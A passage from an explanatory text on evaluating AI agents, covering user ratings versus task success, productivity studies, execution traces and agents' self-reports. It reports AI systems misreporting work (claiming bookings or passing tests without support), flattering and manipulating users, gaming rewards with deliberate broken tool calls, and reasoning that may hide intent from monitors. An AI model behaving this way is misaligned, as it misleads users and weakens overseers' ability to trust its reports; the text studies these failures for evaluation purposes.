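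Coding agents offer more to observe because developers interrupt them, correct them, and keep or delete their code. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a message as pushback if the user corrects the agent, stops it midway, doubts its choice with a question, or changes direction because of something it did. It doesn't count answers to the agent's questions or information the agent couldn't have had. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% including interruptions. By comparison, Nam and colleagues detected feeling in only 8% of messages. The studies differed in their tools, their users, and what they counted. "Use the existing function instead," for example, is pushback but shows no obvious emotion.

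Pushback doesn't always mean that the agent failed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions by Tang et al., which found that developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. It also cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions by Baumann et al., which found that only 44% of the code agents wrote remained in the final commits (saved versions of a project). The other 56% presumably included bad code, but some of it may have been drafts that helped developers decide what to build.

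A commit doesn't prove that the user was happy either. In the OpenHands data, star ratings correlated at only 0.10 with commits and 0.12 with pushes, which send the code to a shared repository. Abandonment is even harder to interpret. An employee who closes the window after the hotel confirmation may have everything they need, or may be phoning a colleague to rebook the trip. The evaluator could distinguish these cases by checking a week later whether the reservation still stood.

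### What users were led to expect

Ratings also depend on what people have heard about a system before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 US crowd workers each used one of six models: a weak, a middling and a strong one from each of the GPT and Claude families. Each person first read a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. A third of the participants read an accurate description of their model, another third read about a stronger model (the "oversold" group), and the rest read about a weaker one (the "undersold" group). Everyone then worked with their model to recreate a picture, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

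Before starting, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. On a scale of usefulness and ease of use, the difference was 0.43 standard deviations. After three tasks, both groups' ratings were closer to the model's real ability, but the gap didn't fully close. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the real model's strength, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

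Morabito and colleagues also looked at what predicted a change of opinion between the start and the end. Each coefficient in the table is the change in opinion, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in that predictor.

| Predictor | Usefulness and ease | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
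| Gain in confidence at working with it | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality was distinguishable from zero, but noise in the quality scores could have hidden a real link. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed no better with one another. The other two predictors also had an advantage because they came from the same person in the same session as the opinions they predicted, and someone in a good mood may answer everything more generously. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that descriptions influence ratings than that performance doesn't.

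If a company introduces a new version of its travel assistant as its smartest yet and says nothing about the old one, it can't tell whether a higher rating comes from the agent or the announcement. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the system's identity or measuring users' expectations beforehand. In a trial of two hotel agents, the simplest precaution is to give both the same name and description.

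### Which questions to ask users

Users are usually the best source on whether the result fits their preferences, how much effort they had to put in and whether the agent's manner was acceptable. This suggests asking the hotel agent's users a few specific questions instead of asking for a general rating.

| Question for the employee | When to ask |
|---|---|
| Did the agent understand what you wanted? | After the run |
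| How often did you have to repeat or correct something? | After the run |
| Were its questions and tone acceptable? | After the run |
| Was the room quiet enough, and the walk short enough? | After the stay |
| Did you change or replace the booking, and why? | After the stay |

If a survey asks about steps the employee couldn't see, such as how widely the agent searched, the employee will probably answer from a general impression of the agent. People will answer only a few questions, and none of them needs to be about the dates or the price, which code can check as soon as the agent makes the booking.

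## Does a satisfied user mean a completed task?

An employee may give the agent five stars for its confirmation message even if the hotel has no reservation. Satisfaction is how well a person says the agent did. Task success is whether the run met requirements that someone can check without asking for an opinion. Ratings are easy to collect, so evaluators are tempted to use satisfaction as a stand-in for success.

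### Pleasant conversations that failed

Companies that build customer-service agents often choose between versions using simulated conversations. A language model plays the customer, a model judge scores the conversations, and the company releases the version with the higher average score. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested whether this procedure picks the agents that complete the customer's task.

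The study used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle retail and airline requests such as changing an order or rebooking a flight. To judge success, code mainly checks whether the database after the conversation matches what the task required. The 25 agents used models from six companies, with most models run at two randomness settings, and produced about 3,700 conversations.

Three people who didn't know which tasks had succeeded rated a separate sample of 150 conversations from 1 to 7. Bodhwani and colleagues counted an average rating of 5 or more as satisfied.

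| Panel's rating | Task failed | Task completed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

A task that satisfied the panel was as likely to have failed as any other. The full range of ratings was no better at predicting success, with an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The three raters agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79), so careless rating doesn't explain this. Their ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back didn't track success either, but all five ratings rose and fell together so closely that they probably measure one general impression.

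In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to purple, small and v-neck. The agent made 12 of the 13 required tool calls correctly but left one of the orders unchanged. It still reported that it had completed both changes, and the panel gave it 5.5.

Bodhwani and colleagues also had model judges score the 25 agents' conversations. One judge played an ordinary shopper and saw only the messages the customer would see, without the task or the tool calls. Its scores separated completed from failed conversations no better than chance (AUC 0.49). The other judge acted as a supervisor, saw the customer's goal and every tool call, and was told to prioritize company policy and solving the problem. Its AUC was 0.73, and 20% of the conversations it rated highly had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. Because the judges also had different instructions,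 the difference in AUC doesn't show how much seeing the tool calls helped. Measuring that would take a test that changes only the evidence. The supervisor judge also wrongly gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, even though it saw every tool call.

### Calibrate, then trust

The supervisor judge was much better at ranking agents than at scoring single conversations. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, its ranking of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their ranking by task success. It ranked the worse agent higher in about 1% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, and in 31% of closer pairs (27 of 87).

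Close pairs are common, especially when a company compares a good agent with a slightly altered version of that agent. More than half of the pairs among the stronger agents were close. Averaging four judges left the error at 31%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Letting the judge abstain when the gap in its scores was within the noise cut the error to about 15%, but it then ranked no more than half of the close pairs.

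Some of these errors may come from noise in the benchmark scores rather than from the judge. Most of the agents' success rates have a standard error of three or four points, so if two agents are five points apart, the lower-scoring one may be better. Bodhwani and colleagues likewise attribute the limit to the agents being nearly equal and the benchmark being unable to separate them, not to weak judges.

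Their advice is to "calibrate, then trust". An evaluator first runs a range of agents on tasks with checkable results and compares the judge's ranking with the true one to find the smallest difference between agents that the judge can detect. The evaluator then relies on the judge, at about $0.60 per decision, for differences at least that large. The evaluator has to repeat the calibration when the judge, the simulated customer or the mix of agents changes, and whenever two agents' scores are close.

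Bodhwani and colleagues suggest adding a free check that each conversation reached a normal end. Among deliberately damaged agents, this check ranked the agents slightly better than the judge did, because most of the damage cut conversations short. But among the 25 ordinary agents, only 3.5% of failures were conversations cut short. For a fixed pass mark, they also advise calibrating against a judge from a different company than the agent's, since Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points out of 7 relative to GPT-5.5.

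A company could follow this advice for its hotel agent by writing 200 test trips with known dates, price caps and cancellation terms. That would show how well the judge spots bookings that break the rules. It wouldn't show whether the judge can tell a quiet hotel from a noisy one, so the company would be trusting the judge's subjective assessments without having tested them.

### How far the finding carries

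The panel's instructions made a gap between satisfaction and success likely. Bodhwani and colleagues told the raters to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The raters also hadn't ordered any T-shirts themselves. A real customer might have been just as pleased when the chat ended, but would have changed their mind when the wrong shirt arrived. The result is therefore good evidence about ratings given straight after a conversation, but weaker evidence about those given once the customer has seen the outcome.

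The customers were simulated too. When Bodhwani and colleagues used another company's model to play the customer, many highly rated conversations still ended with the task incomplete, so the gap between satisfaction and completion doesn't depend on one simulator. Both simulators may still thank an agent more readily than people do, and nobody has repeated the study with live customers. The simulated customer's personality also affected the scores. Agents completed 38% of tasks for both anxious and sceptical customers, but the shopper judge's average satisfaction scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points.

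Only 40 conversations were in the satisfied group, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations is firmer evidence. It was −0.15, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01, so these conversations suggest that any positive link is very weak.

But the sample was unusual. It appears to come from 12 versions of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the paper reports the panel's average score for each. Four versions had settings chosen to severely impair them. One had to stop after six steps and never completed a task, yet the panel gave it 4.64 on average, compared with 4.15 for the standard version, which completed 67% of its tasks. Friendly agents that are always cut off before they can act will weaken any link between satisfaction and success, and few companies would deploy one for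 long.

Satisfaction looks more informative among the 25 ordinary agents. Of the conversations the shopper judge rated as satisfying, 33% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, the shopper judge's average scores favoured the worse agent in only about 10% of pairs. An average over about 150 conversations can show that one agent is much better than another, even if no single rating shows whether a task succeeded. But the average can also be badly misleading, as when one version of Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and scored 5.60 for satisfaction, while GPT-5.4 completed 77% and scored 5.56.

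Bodhwani and colleagues looked for the same gap in an existing collection of maths tutoring conversations, where people had rated the tutor and graders had checked the answers. Of 31 conversations rated 8 or more out of 10, 12 ended with a wrong answer. One student gave 10 out of 10 to a tutor that gave a total of 165 when its own working implied 330. The raters had taken part in the conversations, so the objection about onlookers doesn't apply. But the paper tests the 39% failure rate against a fixed limit of 20%, not against the failure rate among all the conversations. The result therefore shows that satisfied students often had wrong answers, but it doesn't show that ratings were unrelated to correctness.

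All of these tasks had checkable answers, but many tasks given to agents do not. If the employee wants a quiet room, sleeps well and says so, the agent has succeeded, because success here depends only on the employee's opinion. Satisfaction and completion can differ only when a requirement doesn't depend on the user's opinion and the user can't see whether the agent met it. Most subjective tasks have some requirements like that. A reader may love a research summary that leaves out the field's most important experiment, and the employee may love a hotel that breaks the travel policy. The *GAUGE* result is a reason to be cautious about user ratings for these requirements, but it has little bearing on matters of taste.

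### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge an AI tool's help after they have seen the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

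The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The trial measured the developers' beliefs about their speed, not their satisfaction. The task times were also self-reported, but logging time only requires a developer to record how long each task took. Estimating AI's effect requires them to imagine doing the same work without it, which nobody observes. The hotel agent's users would have the same problem if a survey asked how much time it had saved them, because they don't know how long they would have taken to book the trip themselves.

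The 19% slowdown is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects developers' speed. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

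METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the study was missing the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided listing tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Task times had also become harder to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

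The gains developers report from AI have grown much faster than the gains anyone has measured. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed. Median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

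METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, participants spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. The pilot compares two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

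Developers in 2026 are therefore probably faster with AI, but it is unclear by how much, or whether they still overestimate how much it helps. As of May, METR knew of no study besides its 2025 trial that had measured AI's effect on speed and asked the same people to estimate it. That trial had sixteen developers, too few to establish how large such errors usually are, but it shows that experienced developers can think AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

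### When approval becomes the target

The agents discussed so far were not trained to earn high ratings. Many developers, though, train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that a reward signal scores highly. If the reward includes users' approval, training reinforces any behaviour that earns approval, even if it does not help complete the task.

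Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that an assistant can learn to satisfy users without completing their task. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, to handle bookings, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see, and users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead acted as if it had never tried to book, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

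Williams and colleagues trained a model on user feedback in a simulated therapy chat, and it learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use when users rewarded it for doing so. This happened even when only 2% of users responded that way. The model identified those users from hints in their background and behaved normally with everyone else, so average results would have looked fine. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harm but raised the model's scores on safety tests. Using a model judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation.

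The simulated users were built to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would do so. The booking result depends on the weakest assumption, that people dislike hearing that a booking has failed and can't see the tool call. Both are true of the hotel agent's users.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

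Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers warned that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

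OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test of the thumbs reward alone, so it's uncertain how much that reward contributed to the problem. Whatever the cause, the A/B test had a weakness because thumbs ratings were part of both the training reward and the evidence for release. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

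In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how rewarding a chatbot for user approval affects live users. People using Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a reply, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues built a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave this prediction. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

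With a moderate weight, hearts rose by 9.7%. With three times that weight, they rose by 28%, but the chatbot scored lower on a separate model that rated helpfulness. Safety scores fell in both versions. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and when Han and colleagues weighted the reward too heavily, it started closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The prediction model also tended to give proper refusals low scores, since few people send a heart after being refused. A hotel agent trained this way would learn that users dislike it when it enforces the $220 cap.

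Agents can also game signals taken from behaviour. Cursor, which makes the editor used in the METR trial, reports that its coding agent Composer learned to make broken tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Training had discarded any example with an invalid call, so the agent could avoid a penalty by making one. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, and at one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions that a user would have had trouble telling from helpful ones.

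A team can optimize an agent for user approval without training it. For example, a team that tries 20 versions of the hotel agent's instructions and keeps the highest-rated one may be choosing the version that sounds most reassuring. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore advise against choosing between versions by satisfaction alone.

### Satisfaction as a goal of its own

Satisfaction is still worth measuring. In the *GAUGE* panel, 47 of the 64 completed conversations got a rating below 5. If real customers felt the same way, a company that looked only at task success would have counted all 47 as good service while those customers considered going elsewhere. Bodhwani and colleagues describe satisfaction and completion as complementary and recommend that companies check both before a release.

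Approval is also related to whether people return. Han and colleagues found that new users of Meta's chatbot whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in the share of thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like chatbots may both send hearts and come back. They still suggest that ratings reflect something more lasting than a passing mood. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI maintained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

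Task completion and user satisfaction are most useful when evaluators keep them separate. Suppose one hotel agent completes 90% of bookings correctly and averages 3.5 stars, while another completes 70% and averages 4.5. If 4.5 stars counts as 90% and 3.5 as 70%, averaging each agent's two figures gives both agents 80%, which hides that the first has less satisfied users and the second gets more bookings wrong. Separate figures also help evaluators decide what to fix. The employee's comment may explain why a correct booking got a low rating, but if a wrong booking got a high one, someone has to find the mistake in the reservation system or the trace.

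A company could require every version of the agent to meet a minimum standard on dates, price and policy, then use satisfaction ratings to choose among those that pass. Ratings would help most when two versions complete about the same share of bookings, since task success would give no reason to prefer either one.

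## What does a record of an agent's decisions show, and what does it leave out?

When an employee gives five stars to a booking that breaks the travel policy, the rating doesn't help anyone find the mistake. An evaluator has to look at what the agent did, which is possible only if software recorded each step as it happened.

### How a run becomes a trace

Engineers used traces to follow requests through ordinary software before they used them for agents. *Traces* explains the common format that OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes for these records. When the employee sends a request, tracing software creates an identifier for the whole trace and opens the first span, called the root span. Each time the agent calls a model or a tool, the software opens another span. That span stores the trace's identifier, its own identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the span that started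 it. It also stores a name, start and end times, and details called attributes, such as the city in a hotel search. A program can later use the parent identifiers to arrange the spans into a tree, even if they came from different computers.

The hotel run might produce the trace below. The table leaves out the model calls between the tools, which would have their own spans.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Arguments | Result | Seconds |
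|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | invoke_agent travel_assistant | | | 0–48 |
| 2 | 1 | execute_tool read_calendar | next week | client meetings on Tuesday and Wednesday | 3–4 |
| 3 | 1 | execute_tool search_hotels | near client, Monday to Wednesday | 30 hotels | 7–10 |
| 4 | 1 | execute_tool open_travel_policy | hotels | cap of $220 a night | 13–14 |
| 5–8 | 1 | execute_tool hotel_details (four calls) | hotels A, B, C and D | prices and walking times, nothing about noise | 17–25 |
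| 9 | 1 | execute_tool book_hotel | hotel B, two nights, $205 | reservation confirmed | 35–41 |
| 10 | 9 | charge_card | $410 | paid | 37–40 |

Span 9 is the parent of span 10 because the booking tool took the payment as part of its own work. An evaluator can see from this table that the agent opened the policy before it paid. The table also shows that no tool returned anything about noise, although the agent called the hotel quiet in its final message.

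Each span also has a status of "error", "OK" or "unset", where "unset" means that the operation finished without an error. The status is of limited use for evaluation. If the agent had searched for hotels in the wrong week, the search would still have finished normally, so span 3 would show no error.

### Shared names for an agent's steps

Two companies using OpenTelemetry's format can still give the same step different names, so the project also publishes conventions for generative AI. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span called "invoke_agent" covers the agent's work and can store the agent's version, the model it used, and a conversation identifier. If the employee returns an hour later to change hotels, that identifier connects the two runs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names each tool call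 "execute_tool" and lists what its span can hold, including the tool's name, arguments, and result.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also describes a standard way to store a judge's verdict. The record holds the name of the measure, a score, a label such as "pass" and an explanation. Where possible, the software attaches the record to the span that the judge assessed. The label clarifies the score, because a 1 may mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

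These conventions can still change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop at their own pace. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), they were still marked "Development" in that repository, which had no official release by August 21. Datadog's monthly summaries mention no stable version up to October. Anyone comparing agents recorded by different tools should therefore check which version each tool follows.

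Adopting the conventions doesn't guarantee a complete trace. Developers have to add recording code for any tool that their tracing software doesn't cover automatically, so a missing span may mean only that nobody set up the recording. The contents of calls also aren't recorded by default, so the hotel trace would lose its "Arguments" and "Result" columns. An evaluator could see that the agent opened the policy before booking, but couldn't see the cap, the dates or the price.

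### Attaching a rating to a run

A company that stores ratings separately from traces may know that 4% of bookings got a thumbs-down but not which runs to examine. Databricks' *Collect user feedback*, a guide to a tracing tool called MLflow, explains how to connect them:

1. MLflow creates a trace identifier while the agent handles the request.
2. The travel app sends this identifier to the employee's browser along with the agent's reply.
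3. When the employee clicks thumbs-down, the browser sends the identifier back with the click.
4. MLflow stores the rating on the matching trace, along with who gave it and any comment.

MLflow can also attach feedback to a single span, and labels each rating as coming from a person, a model judge or code. If the agent's reply appears word by word, the identifier arrives only at the end, so the app must disable the rating buttons until then.

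Ratings given after checkout need an identifier that still works days later. The Databricks guide also describes letting the app attach its own identifier to the trace, which for a hotel agent could be a trip number. The company could then use the trip number to match a survey sent after the stay to the right run. The guide's sample code disables the rating buttons after one click, so a company that wants ratings both after the run and after the stay would have to change it.

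### The plan, the log and the self-report

A full trace may contain three accounts of the same work. The stated plan is what the agent says it will do, the log is the sequence of tool calls it made, and the self-report is its final message. The agent writes the plan and the self-report, and the surrounding software records the log as the calls happen.

The agent still chooses which calls appear in the log, and training can influence those choices. Cursor's coding agent, for example, learned to make broken calls to avoid a penalty. A log also can't prove the end state. For a booking, it shows only that the booking tool returned a confirmation.

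Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the three accounts in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions in which users often pushed back. Of these sessions, 83% used the coding agent Claude Code, and together they contained 355,942 tool calls. A language model extracted the steps from each plan and the claims from each self-report. The researchers then sorted the steps, tool calls and claims into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

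They measured how far an agent departed from its plan as

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

where P is the plan, L is the log and |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of steps that occurs in the same order in both, with or without other steps in between. A divergence of 0 means the agent carried out every planned step in order, and 1 means it carried out none.

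Suppose the hotel agent had said it would read the calendar, open the policy, search for hotels, read guest reviews and book. It actually searched before opening the policy and never read any reviews. At most three steps appear in the same order in both the plan and the record (calendar, policy, booking), so divergence is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

Omission measures how much of the log the self-report leaves out:

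Omission = 1 − (calls that the report mentions) / (all calls in the log)

The hotel agent made eight tool calls. Its final message said it had booked a quiet hotel close to the client, within policy. "Booked" matches the booking, "close" matches one of the hotel lookups, and "within policy" matches the policy lookup, but "quiet" doesn't match any call. The message reflects three of the eight calls, so omission is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

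### How much the self-reports left out

In the coding sessions, average omission was 0.906, so the self-reports covered about one action in eleven. This is partly because the reports were short. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. Since the method matches each claim to at most one action, a report with four claims can't have an omission score below 0.93 on a log of 59 actions. A good report should also leave out most of the files the agent opened.

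Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the self-report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. The model scored an average of 0.20 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong guesses and missed actions. Length limits this score too, because four correct guesses about a log of 59 actions would score only 0.13.

An evaluator would care more about whether reports mention the most important actions. The sessions included 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting whole folders, but the paper gives no separate omission figure for them. It does show that short reports aren't a useful warning sign, since omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

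Some agents reported results when the log contained no step that would have produced them. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project) when it had only looked at existing material. Similarly, the hotel agent reported "quiet" without ever looking up noise.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't measure how often claims lack support in the log, because their automatic check was unreliable. Simple text matching decided about half of the claims, and a model judged the rest by searching the log for support. To test the model, the researchers checked 99 of its decisions by hand without seeing its answers. The model accepted 29 of the 36 claims they found to be supported, but also 37 of the 63 they found to be unsupported. Its agreement with them was low (kappa = 0.185), so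 they drew no conclusions from the estimate that 35% of claims lacked support.

The human labels were less clear-cut than these numbers make them look. In an earlier round of checking, people could also mark the same claims "partial", and they did so in 77% of judgments. The final round forced a choice between "supported" and "unsupported", so many of the 63 claims may have had some support. Guerdan and colleagues found the same problem with forced choices. Even so, the model clearly marked too many claims as supported. The supervisor judge made a similar mistake when it gave the T-shirt conversation full marks after seeing every tool call.

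### Reports that drift towards the plan

The agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps, and average divergence was 0.36. Departing from the plan didn't make a developer any more likely to change the agent's code later, so an evaluator shouldn't treat it as a fault in itself.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then asked whether a self-report is closer to the plan or the log. They calculated the share of the report's steps that also occur, in order, in the plan, and subtracted the same share for the log. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan. Suppose the hotel agent had reported reading guest reviews and booking the hotel. Both steps are in its plan, but only the booking is in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

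The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the value rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, but were closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it.

Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If the log contains every planned step in order, then anything the report has in common with the plan is also in the log, so the value can't be positive. More generally, low divergence limits how positive the value can be. The link barely weakened when the researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that adjustment doesn't remove this limit. Repeating the calculation with reports shuffled between sessions would show how much of the correlation the formulas produce on their own. Until someone does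 that, the study is weak evidence that agents rewrite their accounts to fit their plans.

The six action types are also very coarse. If reading the calendar and reading the policy both count as "reading", and everything done on hotel websites counts as "network" use, the hotel agent's divergence falls from 0.4 to 0, even though the agent never read the reviews. Agents may therefore depart from their plans more than the study found.

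Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to repeat the study outside coding but couldn't. One of the two collections they considered stored only each action's type and screen position, with none of the agent's own text. An evaluator who wants to compare all three accounts has to save the plan and the self-report from the start.

### Why a log can't explain a choice

Suppose the agent looked at hotel B at $205 and hotel C at $210, both ten minutes from the client, and booked B. It may have compared the prices, picked the first hotel in the list, or followed a hidden instruction in hotel B's description. The log would show the same tool calls in all three cases, because it records only the model's inputs and outputs, and the choice happens in the model's internal calculations.

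Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This text may not explain the action, because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its output and the action doesn't have to follow from it. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, two 2023 papers, by Turpin et al. and Lanham et al., found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. Those papers tested single answers from older models, so they establish that the problem exists but not how common it is in today's agents.

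An evaluator can test a stated reason by changing the supposed cause and running the task again. If the agent wrote that it chose hotel B for its price, the evaluator could swap the prices of hotels B and C and repeat the task 20 times. If the agent kept booking B, price probably wasn't the reason. If it switched to C, price clearly mattered, though other things may have mattered too. The test requires a copy of the hotel website that the evaluator can edit. The results show how the agent tends to behave, but they may not show why it made its choice in one particular run.

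The trace often contains little reasoning to test. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions included any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests the tools had saved summaries instead of the original text. Wang also notes that spans for an agent's steps don't expose the model's private reasoning.

Safety researchers also study a model's written reasoning because it may reveal that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called reading it a promising way to monitor AI systems, but warned that this misses some misbehaviour and could stop working as developers change how they build models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two ways this could happen. A model may leave out important steps if it can solve a problem without writing anything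 down, or hide them if it can control what it writes. Better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) increased the ability to solve problems without writing, and reinforcement learning could increase control over the text. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than expected. Monitors may read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so the finding applies to more than reasoning.

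Written reasoning is therefore more useful for raising suspicions than for dismissing them. If the hotel agent writes that it can't find any noise information and will call the hotel quiet anyway, an evaluator has good reason to check the claim. But the claim may still be unfounded even if the agent writes nothing like this.

### What it costs to keep traces

Traces take up a lot of space. SWE-chat sessions average 460 recorded entries each, counting messages, tool calls and results. OpenTelemetry warns that message text can exceed the size limits of tracing systems. For agents in everyday use, it recommends storing the text elsewhere when volume or privacy is a concern, and keeping only references to it in the spans.

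Companies can also save money by keeping only a sample of traces, but a random sample will miss many of the runs that users rate. If employees rate 5% of 10,000 runs and the company keeps a random tenth of the traces, only about 50 of the 500 rated runs will have a trace. The company could instead keep every trace until the employee has had time to rate the trip, then discard most of the unrated ones.

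Traces also collect private information. The hotel agent's trace could include the employee's phone number or a medical appointment from the calendar. OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default partly for this reason. Wang recommends that before companies start recording content, they decide what to filter, where to send the data, how long to keep it and who can see it.

Removing private details from the record can also remove the evidence an evaluator needs. Without the calendar entries, nobody can later check whether the agent booked the right nights. One compromise is to have code compare the dates while the agent runs and save only whether they matched. This keeps the calendar private, but it works only for checks that someone thought of in advance.

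Even a complete trace covers only what the agent tried. The hotel search returned 30 hotels and the agent opened four. If the trace includes the full search results, an evaluator can check whether any of the other 26 looked better. To check a wider area or another website, someone would have to run a separate search soon afterward, because rooms sell out and prices change.

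## How can a run of many tool calls be scored?

An evaluator who has the trace still has to decide what counts as a good run. An agent can usually reach the same result in several ways. The hotel agent has to read the calendar before it can search the right dates, and search before it can compare hotels. But it can open the travel policy at any point before it books, so the same five calls have four sensible orders.

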